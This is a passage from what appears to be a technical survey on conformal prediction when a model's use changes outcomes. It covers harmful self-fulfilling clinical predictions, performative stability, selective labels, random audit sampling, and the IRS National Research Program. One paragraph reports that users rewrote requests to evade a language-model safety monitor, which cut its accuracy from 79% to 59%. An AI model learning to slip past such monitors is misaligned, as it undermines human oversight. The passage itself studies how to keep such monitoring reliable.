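Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the treatment, loan or release, and Y(0) the outcome without it. The records contain at most one of the two. For a diagnostic test, Y(1) and Y(0) are the same disease status, so "the true label" has one meaning. When they differ, a coverage claim must be about the outcome under a specified action, as with counterfactual coverage in online calibration.

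Suppose the hospital's model now predicts organ failure within a month. The risks without treatment are still 5%, 30% and 80%, and the prediction sets have the same form as before. A drug lowers the risks to 2%, 10% and 30%. The last three columns give the number of patients whose prediction set contains their outcome.

| Tier | Patients | Prediction set | Nobody treated | Everyone treated | Only high tier treated |
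|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | {no failure} | 570 | 588 | 570 |
| Middle | 300 | {no failure, failure} | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| High | 100 | {failure} | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 95% | 91.8% | 90% |

No label is missing here, and the sets are the same in each column. If the hospital treats only the high tier, it will measure 90%, which doesn't contradict the 95%.

Which action the predicted outcome should assume depends on the decision. When the decision is whether to help people at high risk, Guerdan and colleagues treat the outcome without help as the relevant one. For opportunities such as loans and bail, the relevant outcome is the one that follows if the person gets the opportunity. For a defendant, that means behaviour after release, and for a loan applicant, it means repayment of this loan. The loan itself may make default more likely by adding to the applicant's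 debts, or less likely by providing cash. A refused applicant may still default on other debts, but that is a different event.

### Accurate models that do harm

Because decisions alter outcomes, a model can do harm and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer patients, so it gives the therapy only to those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the therapy from the patients who benefited from it.

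Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow group, but it raises six-month survival in the fast group from 20% to 40%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Coverage of {death} for fast-growing tumours | 60% | 80% |

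The new rule causes 20 extra deaths, and both accuracy and coverage improve.

van Amsterdam and colleagues derive exact conditions for a simple case. The model separates two groups. Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or nobody, and afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The proportions of the two groups stay the same. If treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, AUROC can't fall after deployment. The rule does harm exactly when it withdraws a treatment that would have helped a group or introduces one that hurts it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on historical data.

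Only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes moved away from the other group's or towards them.

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Before deployment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
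| High-risk patients | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments, harmful rules could raise AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The bottom row also includes the opposite mistake, in which a monitoring team might withdraw a useful model because AUROC falls after a hospital begins treating high-risk patients and the treatment works. Missing tests can cause a similar false alarm, but in this case every outcome is recorded.

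The table is a way to check past deployments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend relying on it for new models, and prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares patients' outcomes.

The harm in the radiotherapy example does show up in calibration, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. A benefit would show up too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or had no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The proof assumes that each group has its own predicted risk. If several groups shared a prediction, a benefit in one could cancel a harm in another, and the model would still look calibrated.

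### Prevented events that look like overprediction

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and many of the predicted events never happen. A standard evaluation then shows that the model overestimates risk, and more effective treatment makes the model look worse.

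Recalibrating on the new outcomes can undo the benefit of treatment. In the organ failure example, the model gives the high tier an 80% risk, doctors treat those patients, and 30% of them have organ failure. Suppose the hospital corrects the prediction to 30%, and doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%. They stop treating the high tier, and 80% of its patients have organ failure. The next correction restores the 80% prediction, and doctors start treating the tier again. No single prediction is right for this tier, because any prediction of at least 50% leads to a 30% rate of organ failure, and any lower prediction leads to an 80% rate.

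A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on older records predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital denies such patients ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no new data on how these patients do with it.

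Both scenarios are illustrations and don't measure how often such loops occur. One remedy that Balcarcel and colleagues discuss is prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome for each specified treatment. It requires trial data or an assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's advice, because if they usually follow it, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success.

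### Coma patients whose recovery nobody could observe

Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients who are in a coma after cardiac arrest and seem unlikely to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients from one medical centre who were comatose after cardiac arrest. It treats the outcome as known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered. Nobody could observe whether the other 1,429 would have recovered with continued treatment, because 867 had life support withdrawn and 562 had organ failure or another arrest.

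Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered. Counting all patients with unknown outcomes as failures gives a recovery rate of 29%, and counting them all as recoveries gives 86%. A model trained on data that counts them as failures would largely learn to predict when doctors stop treatment.

Shen and colleagues also had expert opinions from earlier research, in which three to five experts read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. The experts chose from seven ranges, and most of their answers were 1% or lower. The researchers turned the answers into an average probability for each patient. They then trained neural networks, varying the extra weight on known poor outcomes and the penalty for departing from the expert average.

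The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Influence of expert guesses | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are indistinguishable by AUROC. But in the patients for whom doctors most need a prognosis, the predictions of the model trained only on known outcomes differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. Using expert guesses in training closed this gap but made predictions worse for patients with known outcomes. Both models that used the guesses had worse Brier scores than the 0.218 that would result from giving every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance of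 recovery.

One likely reason for the conflict is that the models used only a short list of early clinical features, while doctors knew more. Patients who are similar on those features may include some who recovered and others whose condition led doctors to stop treatment, and a single probability can't be accurate for both groups.

Shen and colleagues don't treat the expert guesses as true outcomes. The experts may share the pessimism that led to withdrawal, and agreeing with them would then repeat an old error. The guesses could replace the missing labels in an estimate of coverage, as a lender's default probabilities did for refused applicants, with the same risk of error.

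### Retraining until the model is stable

Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they are supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit and deploy a model and the data distribution shifts in response. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution its deployment produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

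Suppose a bank charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults, and higher interest causes some defaults. If the bank predicts a default rate of θ, the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ. A prediction of 20% leads to an actual rate of 30%. Retraining raises the prediction to 30%, which leads to an actual rate of 35%. With repeated retraining, the actual rate rises to 37.5% and so on towards 40%. At 40% the prediction is correct, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

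*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little. β limits how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. In the bank's example with squared error, ε is 0.5, which is less than the γ/β of 1, so retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if the condition fails, and that a stable model need not exist. The high tier's risk of organ failure is such a case, because the treatment threshold makes the outcome jump when the prediction changes slightly.

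A prediction can be stable whether or not its result is good. The prediction of 0% survival without ECMO is stable and perfectly calibrated because nobody with that prediction gets ECMO and all of them die.

### Conformal prediction at a stable point

A threshold calibrated before deployment may be wrong once people have responded to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage under the distribution that a stable model produces. Their sensitivity L satisfies, for any two models f and g,

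total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L × distance between f and g,

where D(f) is the distribution of features and labels after the deployment of f. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The set contains the true label" is one such event, so this distance limits how much coverage can change.

In outline, their method for models with continuous parameters has four steps.

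1. Deploy a model, collect labelled cases and retrain, then repeat until the influence of the starting model has faded.
2. Continue for some more rounds and average the models from those rounds.
3. Deploy the average model and collect fresh labelled cases.
4. Use those cases to set the conformal threshold.

If the final model is within distance e of the stable one, coverage under the stable distribution is at least 1 − α − Le. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), L = 0.5 and e = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

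Getting close to the stable model takes more data when feedback is strong. If the event rate is a + Lθ, the stable prediction is a/(1−L). An error of one percentage point in a therefore becomes an error of two points at L = 0.5 and ten points at L = 0.9. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this takes about 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method with informative sets can avoid a worst-case shortfall in coverage of order

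1/((1−L)√n),

which gives a sample cost of order 1/(1−L)². Their method for a finite list of models, which doesn't need a smooth loss, has a guarantee that costs up to 1/(1−L)³, or 1,000 times as many cases at L = 0.9.

These are rates for large samples. In simulations, the number of cases needed to come within two points of the target was about 107/(1−L)² + 97. This gives 204 cases without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, about 2.6 times as many.

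The paper proves that no sample size is enough when feedback is strong. Its abstract gives the condition for this impossibility as L > 1, but the theorem gives it as L ≥ 1. The theorem's condition is the one to use, because the proof works at L = 1 and any example that satisfies the sensitivity limit with L = 1 also satisfies it for every larger L.

The proof compares two worlds, using a small number ε. When the model predicts θ, the event has probability θ + ε in the first world, capped at 1 − ε, and θ − ε in the second, with a minimum of ε. Retraining pushes the prediction up to 1 − ε in the first world and down to ε in the second, so a single-label set that covers 90% must be {event} in the first and {no event} in the second. But at any given prediction the two probabilities differ by at most 2ε, so for any sample size, ε can be small enough that the two worlds can't be reliably told apart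 from the data.

The result describes the worst case, so a system with L above 1 may still have useful sets at its stable point. It also doesn't apply to a model that stays fixed. If a hospital stops retraining, collects new labelled cases under the deployed model and calibrates on them, ordinary conformal prediction gives 90% coverage for any L, as long as conditions don't change again. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L in pilot deployments and, if it is 1 or more, reducing the model's influence on decisions instead of collecting more data.

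In their lending example, a bank approves applicants who score at least θ on a scale from 0 to 1, and a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. Moving θ affects only the applicants whose decision changes, so if the density of scores never exceeds B, L = λB. If a loan changes the probability of default by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly, L is 0.2. With the same loan effect, if scores are so concentrated that moving θ by 0.01 changes the decision for 4% of applicants, L is 0.8 and the bank needs about 25 times as many samples as it would without feedback.

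However, L depends on units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same bank's L would be a hundred times smaller. Comparing L with 1 makes sense only on a scale like the one in the proofs, where the distance between models is a difference in predicted probability.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real credit data to simulate applicants who manipulate their features. As manipulation increased, the coverage of intervals calibrated on historical data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target but made the intervals wider.

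### Lowering a threshold in safe steps

A lender may need protection at every deployment, including those before the model becomes stable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold so cautious that it causes no loss, such as sending every application to a human reviewer. They then lower it in steps. After collecting n labelled cases under the current threshold λ_old, the method chooses the lowest new threshold λ for which

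average loss at λ + margin for sampling error + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

The last term on the left allows for people's response to the new threshold. With a limit of 30%, a sampling margin of 3 points and τ = 1, the threshold can be lowered by 0.1 only if the measured loss is at most 17%. The process stops when the next step would be too small.

If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, then with probability 1 − δ the expected loss stays within the limit at every step. The final threshold's loss is also within a chosen tolerance of the limit, so the threshold is not too cautious. The user must choose τ from knowledge of the problem. If the sample is too small for the chosen tolerance, the method returns the safest threshold.

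Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a loss doesn't always guarantee coverage. But coverage fits the framework if the loss counts misses. Li and colleagues use this loss as an example, although they state their theorem for continuous losses. The clearer difference is that their guarantee holds for each deployment along the way.

In the experiment, software automatically approves credit applications with a low predicted risk and refers the rest to human reviewers. The loss counts automatic approvals of people who later fall seriously behind on payments. Applicants respond by lowering their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that gets them approved, but their true outcomes don't change. With 2,000 cases per step, the method kept the expected loss below its limit of 0.3 when τ was large enough for the theorem to apply, and also for some smaller values. Half the applicants in this sample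 fell seriously behind, so approving everyone would give a loss of only 0.5, which makes 0.3 a loose limit.

A second experiment controlled the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Only 6.4% of people there fell seriously behind, so most cases had no loss and the researchers used 10,000 cases per step.

### When labels are also missing

Both methods assume that every deployment supplies labelled cases drawn from everyone affected. In the credit experiment, these cases include applicants the software didn't approve. A lender that learns only how approved applicants repay doesn't have such a sample, so neither theorem solves the problem of selective labels.

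Valdrighi and colleagues, whose example showed how retraining on accepted applicants can go as wrong as the model allows, also propose a remedy. They assume that each refused applicant's chance of repaying lies in a known range, and train on an upper bound for the loss within that range. If κ is the largest difference this can make to one round of retraining, the model's long-run distance from the stable one is at most

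κ/(1 − η), where η = εβ/γ < 1.

Hidden labels determine κ, which shrinks as the ranges narrow or refusals become rarer. Feedback then multiplies the error by 2 at η = 0.5 and by 10 at η = 0.9.

In a 400-round lending simulation, this method ended closer to the stable model than the alternatives that also lacked refused applicants' labels. The ranges for refused applicants narrowed to an average of 16% to 24%. They came from an assumed limit on how quickly the chance of repayment changes with an applicant's features, which data on accepted applicants can't establish. The theory also concerns whole populations and the stability of a model, so it gives no coverage guarantee for a finite sample.

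For a single new deployment, existing results do give a simple bound on coverage. Suppose labels are missing at random and there is overlap. By the result from Lei and Candès, errors in the testing probabilities reduce coverage under the current distribution by at most some amount u. Deploying a new model, while keeping the prediction sets fixed, reduces it further by at most the total variation distance v between the old and new distributions. Coverage is then at least

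1 − α − u − v.

With a 90% target, u = 3 points and v = 4 points, that is 83%. The weak point is v, because it depends on the labels everyone would have under a model that the lender hasn't yet deployed.

Defining the outcome under a specific action can remove some of the feedback. In the bank's lending example, moving the approval threshold changes who gets a loan but not how any given applicant would repay one. If the prediction sets are meant to contain repayment after a loan, their target stays the same at every threshold and L no longer matters. Refused applicants still have no labels, and handling that gap requires overlap or bounds.

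Feedback remains if people change their behaviour or their features in response to the model. A guarantee would then need a limit on how much people respond. It would also need a way to learn about refused applicants under each new model, because labels from an earlier deployment describe people who were responding to a different model.

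## Testing a random sample to check coverage

Weights, bounds and outcome models are meant to compensate for labels that the hospital never collected. The hospital can also collect some of those labels through an audit sample, which is a set of cases selected for labelling with known probabilities. If software picks the patients at random, neither their symptoms nor a doctor's hunch can influence the choice.

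### What random selection fixes

When doctors chose 60 low-tier patients to test based on unrecorded symptoms, weighting gave an estimate of 78% for coverage among all patients, when the true figure was 95%. Suppose the hospital keeps those results and also tests a random 54 of the 540 patients whom the doctors left untested. Ten of the 540 are sick, so the 54 include one sick patient on average. The doctors' 460 tests count once each and give 420 correct sets. The 54 random tests count ten times each and give another 530 on average. The total is 950 out of 1,000, so on average the hospital gets the correct 95% without knowing how the doctors chose whom to test.

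Testing a random sample works for the same reason that withholding alerts at random did. Labels are missing at random by design, every patient has some chance of being tested, and the hospital knows the exact weights. Three other conditions must still hold.

**The check requires the selected patients to take the test.** Suppose 10% of them don't turn up, and the sets are right for 95% of those who do. Coverage among all selected patients could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

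An audit measures coverage for the patients who arrived while it was running, under the model and treatments in use at the time. Its result applies to later patients only if the population stays the same.

**The reference test has to be accurate.** Suppose it misses 15 of the 30 sick patients in the low tier, perhaps because their disease is at an early stage, but makes no other errors. Even if the hospital tests all 1,000 patients, it will record only 185 as sick, 170 of them covered. Coverage among the sick will then appear to be 92%, above a 90% target, but it is actually 85%.

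### How many tests an audit takes

If coverage is about 90%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865 random labels.

This number hardly depends on how many patients the hospital has, provided it has many more than 865. Estimating coverage among the sick takes many more tests, because only sick patients count towards the 865. At 5% prevalence, the hospital has to test about 17,300 randomly chosen patients to find that many. With a margin of error of five percentage points, it would need 139 sick patients and about 2,780 tests.

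Stratified sampling can reduce the number of tests needed by testing some score bands at higher rates than others. The table shows a hypothetical population with 5% prevalence in which the sets cover 45 of every 50 sick patients.

| Score band | Patients per 1,000 | Sick | Sets include "sick" | Tests, simple random sample | Tests, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 800 | 1 | No | 13,840 | 4,700 |
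| Borderline | 100 | 4 | No | 1,730 | 3,250 |
| High | 100 | 45 | Yes | 1,730 | 920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | | 17,300 | 8,870 |

The best allocation puts more tests in a band if it has many patients, their outcomes are hard to predict, or finding a sick patient there would change the estimate a lot. One more sick patient in the high band would raise coverage by 0.2 points, from 45/50 to 46/51, while one more in either of the other bands would lower it by 1.8 points.

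The saving depends on how well the score separates the missed patients from the healthy ones. If the hospital merged the two lower bands, it would need about 16,300 tests, hardly fewer than without stratification. Even with three bands, the result for the lowest band depends on about six sick patients.

The hospital has to guess the rates in each band when it plans the sample. A bad guess makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it, because the weights come from the selection probabilities. Testing only the patients whose results would be most informative can bias the audit, because some patients then have no chance of being tested.

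### Enough labels to set every class's threshold

An audit can also supply new thresholds after a change of unknown kind. Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't do this. In the three-tier example, the hospital sees 600 patients in the low tier, 300 in the middle and 100 in the high, and 200 of them are sick. If the sick patients number 0, 120 and 80 in the three tiers, the right threshold for "sick" is 0.70. If they number 30, 90 and 80, the right threshold is 0.95. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use them to tell which threshold is right.

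A method that uses only the tiers has to add "sick" to the sets of at least 200 patients, a third of the low tier, to cover 90% of the sick in the second world. These additions are all unnecessary in the first world.

Han and colleagues instead label some target cases from each class and set the threshold at one of the highest scores. For a 90% target, the chance that all m labelled scores in a class fall below the correct threshold is at most 0.9^m. With K classes and a permitted failure probability δ, the method gives a class a finite threshold only if

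0.9^m ≤ δ/(2K).

For two classes and 95% confidence, the right side is 0.0125, so the hospital needs 42 patients from each class. With fewer sick patients, it has to include "sick" in every set. Ordinary class-by-class calibration needs only nine per class, but it guarantees coverage on average over possible calibration samples. The audit's guarantee holds for both classes at once in at least 95% of audits. At 5% prevalence, finding 42 sick patients takes an average of 840 random tests.

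Getting every threshold within ε of its correct value, with a fixed level of confidence, takes a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε², provided that scores aren't too sparse near the correct thresholds. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

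A random sample also has to include enough cases from rare classes. In one simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, labelling about 31,400 random cases (345 × 91) still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

High confidence also makes the sets larger. On recordings of 60 human actions, performed by people who were not in the model's training data, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels with 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149.

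### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

If labels are scarce, an organisation may prefer to use some of them to learn where its model fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a labelled sample from the target population into two random halves.

1. On the first half, record whether the existing model's top label was right, and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the case's features and the existing model's outputs.
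2. On the second half, calculate nonconformity scores and set the conformal threshold.

The simplest version uses the audit model to correct the probabilities. With two labels, if the existing model predicts "healthy" and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "sick". Ordinary conformal calibration on the second half then guarantees coverage among everyone, no matter how the population has changed or how poor the audit model is.

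A stricter version keeps the original scores but guarantees coverage within groups defined by the audit model, such as cases where it gives the existing model at most a 70% chance of being right. An imperfect audit model puts some cases in the wrong group. For cases that truly belong to a group, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases misplaced) / (share of all cases in the true group).

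If the target is 90%, the group contains 10% of cases, and the audit model misplaces 1% of all cases, guaranteed coverage falls by 11 points to 79%. Small groups therefore need a very accurate audit model.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with five classes and on tumour images. In both, 10% of the target cases had shifted, and in the tumour data these cases came from a different hospital. Every method in the table used 1,000 labels and had overall coverage of about 90%. Simulated cases are "hard" if the existing model had at most a 50% chance of being right, and images are "hard" if it was right for at most a third of similar images.

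| Method | Simulated data: coverage, hard cases | Simulated data: average set size | Tumour images: coverage, hard cases | Tumour images: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 45% | 1.19 | 22% | 1.04 |
| Retrained model | 68% | 2.42 | 89% | 1.20 |
| Audit model, corrected probabilities | 84% | 1.76 | 87% | 1.03 |
| Audit model, guarantee by group | 90% | 1.94 | 86% | 1.07 |

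Retraining did slightly better on the hardest images, but its sets were larger on average. With only 200 labels in the simulation, the audit methods covered between 56% and 74% of hard cases, because half of those labels were too few to train a good audit model.

For a hospital, the main condition is that the labelled sample comes from the patients the guarantee is meant to cover. If the sample contains only patients chosen by doctors, "unknown shift" doesn't include the difference between them and everyone else. The method also groups patients by the model's reliability instead of by disease. The example hospital's model is right for 95% of the low tier, so a perfect audit model would rate that tier as reliable. The prediction sets for that tier could still be {healthy}, which would miss the same 30 sick patients.

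### Asking for labels at random during use

A one-off audit becomes outdated, so an organisation may want to keep labelling randomly chosen cases. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that either outputs a prediction set or requests the true label for each case, but never both. Its prediction sets are therefore never checked against the true labels.

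The system asks for the label with a fixed probability ε. It chooses a threshold m from a list of values between 0 and 1, where larger values give larger sets. A threshold's reward is 1 − m(1−β) if its set would contain the true label and zero otherwise. The user chooses β to control how much coverage matters relative to set size. After a label arrives, the system can calculate this reward for every threshold, including those it has never used.

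Each threshold has a running total. The total rises by 1 in a round without a query and changes by 1 − (1 − reward)/ε in a round with one, where ε is the chance of a query. If ε is 5% and the set would have missed, a query subtracts 19, which offsets the 19 points added on average between queries. The total is therefore an unbiased estimate of the threshold's cumulative reward. The system picks thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with high totals.

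For T cases and M thresholds, the method queries a share of about 1/T^(1/3) and guarantees that expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Each query counts as a miss in this formula. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 cases, the system queries 4.6% of cases, but the guarantee is 22 percentage points below β. With a million cases, it queries 1% and the guarantee is 4.7 points below β. The theorem would therefore guarantee little for a hospital with a few thousand patients.

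Coverage in the experiments was better than the guarantee. The researchers used the method on a monitor that sorts requests to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% because some users had rewritten their requests to evade it. The method queried labels for about 5% of requests and gave somewhat larger sets than adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, at similar coverage.

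The theorem allows any sequence of cases fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover patients or applicants who change their behaviour in response to earlier predictions. Skalse and colleagues also prove that varying the query probability from case to case can't improve the worst-case guarantee, though it may help when the data have a pattern to exploit.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used random audits. Its ordinary audits have a selective labels problem, because a formula selects the returns most likely to contain errors and the agency learns little about the rest. Its National Research Program therefore audits a stratified random sample of individual tax returns. The IRS uses the results mainly to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to update the formula that selects ordinary audits (*National Research Program Overview*,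 2023). Returns without errors are as important for updating the formula as returns with large errors, because the formula has to distinguish between the two.

The program stratifies its sample for the same reason the hospital does. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the IRS oversampled high-income returns in the first round so it could draw conclusions about smaller groups of taxpayers.

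GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, shows how the three remaining conditions work out in practice. Refusal is a smaller problem than in medicine, because the IRS has legal authority to examine taxpayers' records. The reference test is a serious weakness, because examiners miss some errors. They found an average of $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax for 2014–2016. A statistical adjustment for missed errors, based on differences between examiners, raised the estimate to $278 billion. Even this could be too low if there are some kinds of error that no examiner finds. In a pilot study, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the program's usual examiners did.

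Applying estimates from earlier years to a later one also assumes that behavior hasn't changed. The IRS published its tax gap estimates for 2014–2016 in October 2022, then projected that $688 billion of the taxes owed for 2021 was not paid on time. The projection generally assumes that people complied with tax law at the same rates as in the earlier years.

The IRS's random audit sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007–2014, and the IRS now plans about 4,000. Since the 2019 tax year, it has used AI models to score returns before sampling. For 2021, it selected 1,500 returns in a sample where every return had a chance of selection, and another 2,500 from returns whose filers likely owed much more tax. The second sample can't represent all taxpayers by itself. GAO reports that the smaller total will make the overall estimate less certain.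 The number of sampled returns that claimed a tax credit for low-income workers fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500, which alone would roughly double the margin of error for that group.

Examiners are also scarce. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

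### Blood tests, biopsies, loans and release from jail

A tax audit costs an honest taxpayer time and worry, but the consequences of random selection can be much worse in other settings.

| Random action | Main risks | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blood test | Discomfort, laboratory costs | Patient and hospital |
| Extra biopsy | Bleeding, infection, anxiety | Mostly the patient |
| Loan to an applicant the model would refuse | Default, damaged credit record | Lender and borrower |
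| Release of someone a judge would detain | Missed court date, new crime | The court and possible victims |

A hospital can ask patients to consent to an extra biopsy, but many may refuse, and then the sample is no longer random. Borrowers can also decline a loan, but possible victims of crime have no such choice when a court releases someone at random. Where the law requires a judge to decide each case, a lottery would also replace the judge's decision. The Dane County trial avoided this by randomising what information the judge received instead of whether the defendant was released.

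The example lender already sees outcomes for the 60% of applicants it approves, so it needs to lend only to a random sample of the refused 40%. If every set includes the most likely label, about 307 such loans would be enough to estimate coverage among all applicants to within two points. The average default risk among refused applicants is 42.5%, so about 130 of the loans would default. If each loan is $375 and the lender loses half of it on a default, the audit would cost about $24,000 before counting interest from the borrowers who repay.

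Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, call approving everyone impractical, because a false approval usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns. In each round, their method approves a few applicants who would otherwise be refused, while limiting the expected share of bad outcomes among all approvals. The example lender's usual approvals have a 5% default rate. With a limit of 8%, it could add about 52 random loans per round of 1,000 applicants, so the 307 loans would take about six rounds. This calculation uses the true risks. A real lender doesn't know how likely refused applicants are to repay, so it would have to be more cautious.

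Even if the cost were small, a random audit would expose people to a risk mainly for the benefit of others. The IRS answers that better selection formulas spare honest taxpayers unnecessary audits in later years. This argument is more convincing for taxpayers, who file every year, than for a patient who has a biopsy once and may never benefit from the improved model.

People with identical records may also object to being treated differently. A common response is to randomise only near the decision threshold, where a slightly different score would have changed the decision and neither choice is clearly better, but the audit then gives no information about patients far from the threshold. In the population with three score bands, suppose the hospital tests the high band and audits only the borderline one. Without further assumptions, coverage among the sick could be as low as 5%, if everyone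 in the lowest band were sick. Assuming that the lowest band has no higher risk than the borderline band narrows the range to 56%–92%, which includes the true figure of 90%.

Another option is to use variation that already exists, such as the random assignment of defendants to judges who differ in leniency. This exposes nobody to a new risk, but it provides no data on people whom every judge would detain.

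A small permanent audit is easier to justify where the test is safe. If a hospital network sees 100,000 patients a year and tests a random 1% of them, it gets 1,000 labels, enough to estimate overall coverage to within two percentage points. At 5% prevalence, though, only about 50 of those patients are sick, so the margin for coverage among the sick is about eight points. Pooling three years of results, as the IRS has done since 2006, would reduce that margin to about five points if the population and the model stayed the same.
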